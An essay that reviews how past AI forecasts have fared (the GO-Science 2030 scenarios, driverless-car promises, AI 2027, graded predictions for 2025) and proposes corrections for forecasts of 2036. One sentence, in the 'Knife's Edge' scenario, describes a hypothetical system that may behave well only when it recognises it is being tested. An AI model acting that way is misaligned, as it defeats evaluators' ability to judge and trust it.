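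### The British scenarios of 2023

The Government Office for Science prepared an earlier set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five futures, none meant as a prediction. The office left out largely favourable futures because it wanted to give officials difficult problems to work on. We can't mark such scenarios right or wrong as a set, but we can check which parts are already out of date.

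In the least advanced scenario, "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video. People use semi-autonomous agents only where they have overcome the practical difficulties of installing them. An "AI bust" in 2025 has driven investors towards fusion power and quantum computing. In reality, AI surpassed the abilities described here at least four years before 2030, and the bust didn't happen.

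The scenario at the other end is "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which a company claims to have built AGI as 2030 approaches. Its system can work on one task for days or weeks, and evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Some of the experts consulted thought this scenario implausible by 2030.

Part of this scenario has also happened earlier than forecast. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and its subordinate agents worked on an operating system for eight days. But the system in the scenario also has long-term memory and can do almost any task without being trained for it, and no current model comes close to that.

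The study underestimated the pace of software progress in some scenarios, but it probably overestimates the pace of progress in physical machines in another. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", robots and driverless vehicles are disrupting labour markets by 2030, and taxis and freight are among the sectors where AI use is most concentrated. That would require extraordinary growth from today's few thousand driverless taxis.

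### Cars came late

Driverless cars are the best-known case of forecasts that were too optimistic. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020, in Phoenix, and most Americans still can't do so where they live.

In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, the most advanced service, had a little over 4,000 cars in September 2026.

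These men all had something to sell and were talking about roughly the same technology. They mainly underestimated the work that remains after a good demonstration. A car that handles 99% of journeys safely is impressive to ride in but far from safe enough to run without a driver. Even when the cars are ready, a company has to map each city, satisfy its regulators and buy the fleet.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, was also too fast, though by much less. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, two years of predicted progress would take just over three years.

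The group did not present the scenario's dates as its median forecast. When the scenario came out, the group's rough median for a "superhuman coder" was 2028, according to jessicata's collection. Eli Lifland, a group member, later gave a date of May 2031 for an automated coder, a similar milestone.

The collection also contains 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata has graded. Eight expected faster progress than occurred, one (jessicata's own) expected slower progress, one was partly correct and one was correct. The correct one came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks.

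Some of the eight missed by much more than others. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI claimed a solution about eight months after that deadline. Another said that within six months the agent Manus would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs, and nothing close to that has happened since.

The grades also depend on interpretation. In early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Jessicata marked this as false "in the relevant sense", since the number of lines is a poor measure of useful work. A commenter replied that Amodei might have meant lines of code.

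### Is there a pattern?

The record only partly supports the idea that forecasters consistently underrate progress on benchmarks and overrate how soon AI will work in the physical world and change the economy, so a reader can't correct every forecast just by looking at its subject.

The claim about benchmarks does not hold for 2025. One of the eight predictions that were too fast was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of that year. The best score jessicata found was 37.2%. Kokotajlo's group also expected faster measurable progress than occurred. In 2026, forecasts mostly underestimated progress, at least in mathematics and software, so adjusting for the 2025 errors would have made forecasts for 2026 worse.

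Forecasts of physical deployment fit the claim better, but the direction of the error depended on the forecaster. Company leaders promised that driverless cars would arrive much sooner than they did. Kokotajlo, writing after a decade of broken promises, overcorrected and doubted that driverless cars would arrive by 2040. Within about five years of his forecast, cars were driving themselves around more than a dozen cities.

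Forecasts of AI's economic effect have been much too fast about replacing office workers. Forecasts of how many people would use AI have been closer, and some were too slow. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS, but Kokotajlo had allowed until 2040 for a billion people to use AI daily. Downloading an app takes a minute, whereas a company that wants to replace a department has to reorganise its work and work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

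Short pauses in adoption have also been a poor guide to later growth. GO-Science noted in its 2024 study that visits to the ChatGPT website had fallen for three consecutive months in 2023. More recently, traffic barely grew for seven months before rising by nearly 20% to a record.

Forecasters have most seriously underestimated how fast AI would progress on digital tasks whose results a program can check, and most seriously overestimated progress on things that need a fleet of machines or a reorganised workplace. Their forecasts for open-ended office work have not yet been clearly too slow or too fast.

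Even this conclusion rests on only a few cases, and they are not a random sample. People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong. As jessicata points out, people who make striking predictions about the near future also tend to expect a lot from AI, so a collection of such predictions will contain too many that expected progress too soon. A search for sceptics whom AI's mathematical results in 2026 proved wrong would produce the opposite bias.

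Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge how reliable its methods are. They add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which makes a ten-year forecast hard to score because the test will probably be useless long before the forecast comes due. Saturation also hides how wrong a forecast was, because once a model scores nearly 100%, the test can't show how much more it could do.

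Most of the forecasts checked here covered a year or two, and the target date for Kokotajlo's list hasn't arrived. Using the errors measured so far to estimate how wrong a ten-year forecast might be is therefore an extrapolation.

### Correcting a forecast for 2036

These forecasts can be compared by how long each result took relative to how long the forecaster expected. The result Todd forecast for 2030 took about a fifth of the expected time. The progress that *AI 2027* forecast for 2025 took about one and a half times as long as expected. The service Brin expected within five years took eight if availability in one city counts, and has already taken 14 if it has to be available to most Americans.

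Applying these ratios in full would overcorrect, because Todd's error came from an unusually good year in one field, and good and bad years can cancel out over ten years. For digital work that can be checked, the evidence seems to justify cutting the expected time by about half at most.

| What the forecast for 2036 is about | Correction to the ten-year wait | Corrected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
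| Digital work that a program can check | Half as long | Late 2031 |
| Open-ended office work | Between two-thirds and one and a half times as long | 2033 to 2041 |
| Robots or vehicles in wide use, promised by a company that sells them | One and a half to three times as long | 2041 to 2056 |
| The same, forecast by a cautious outsider | No clear correction | 2036 |

These are rough judgements, and the last row rests mainly on Kokotajlo's doubts about cars.

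Assuming that AGI has not arrived by 2036 makes slow progress more likely, so the first correction should also be smaller. It would be reasonable to move the date two or three years earlier instead of five, to about 2034. The correction should be reduced less if the forecaster had already made this assumption.

When a forecast gives a quantity instead of a date, the error can be larger than most readers would guess. Suppose one forecaster expects the number of driverless cars to grow by 50% a year and another expects it to double every year. After one year, the second forecast is only a third higher than the first. After ten years, the first forecast is 58 times today's number and the second is about 1,000 times today's number.
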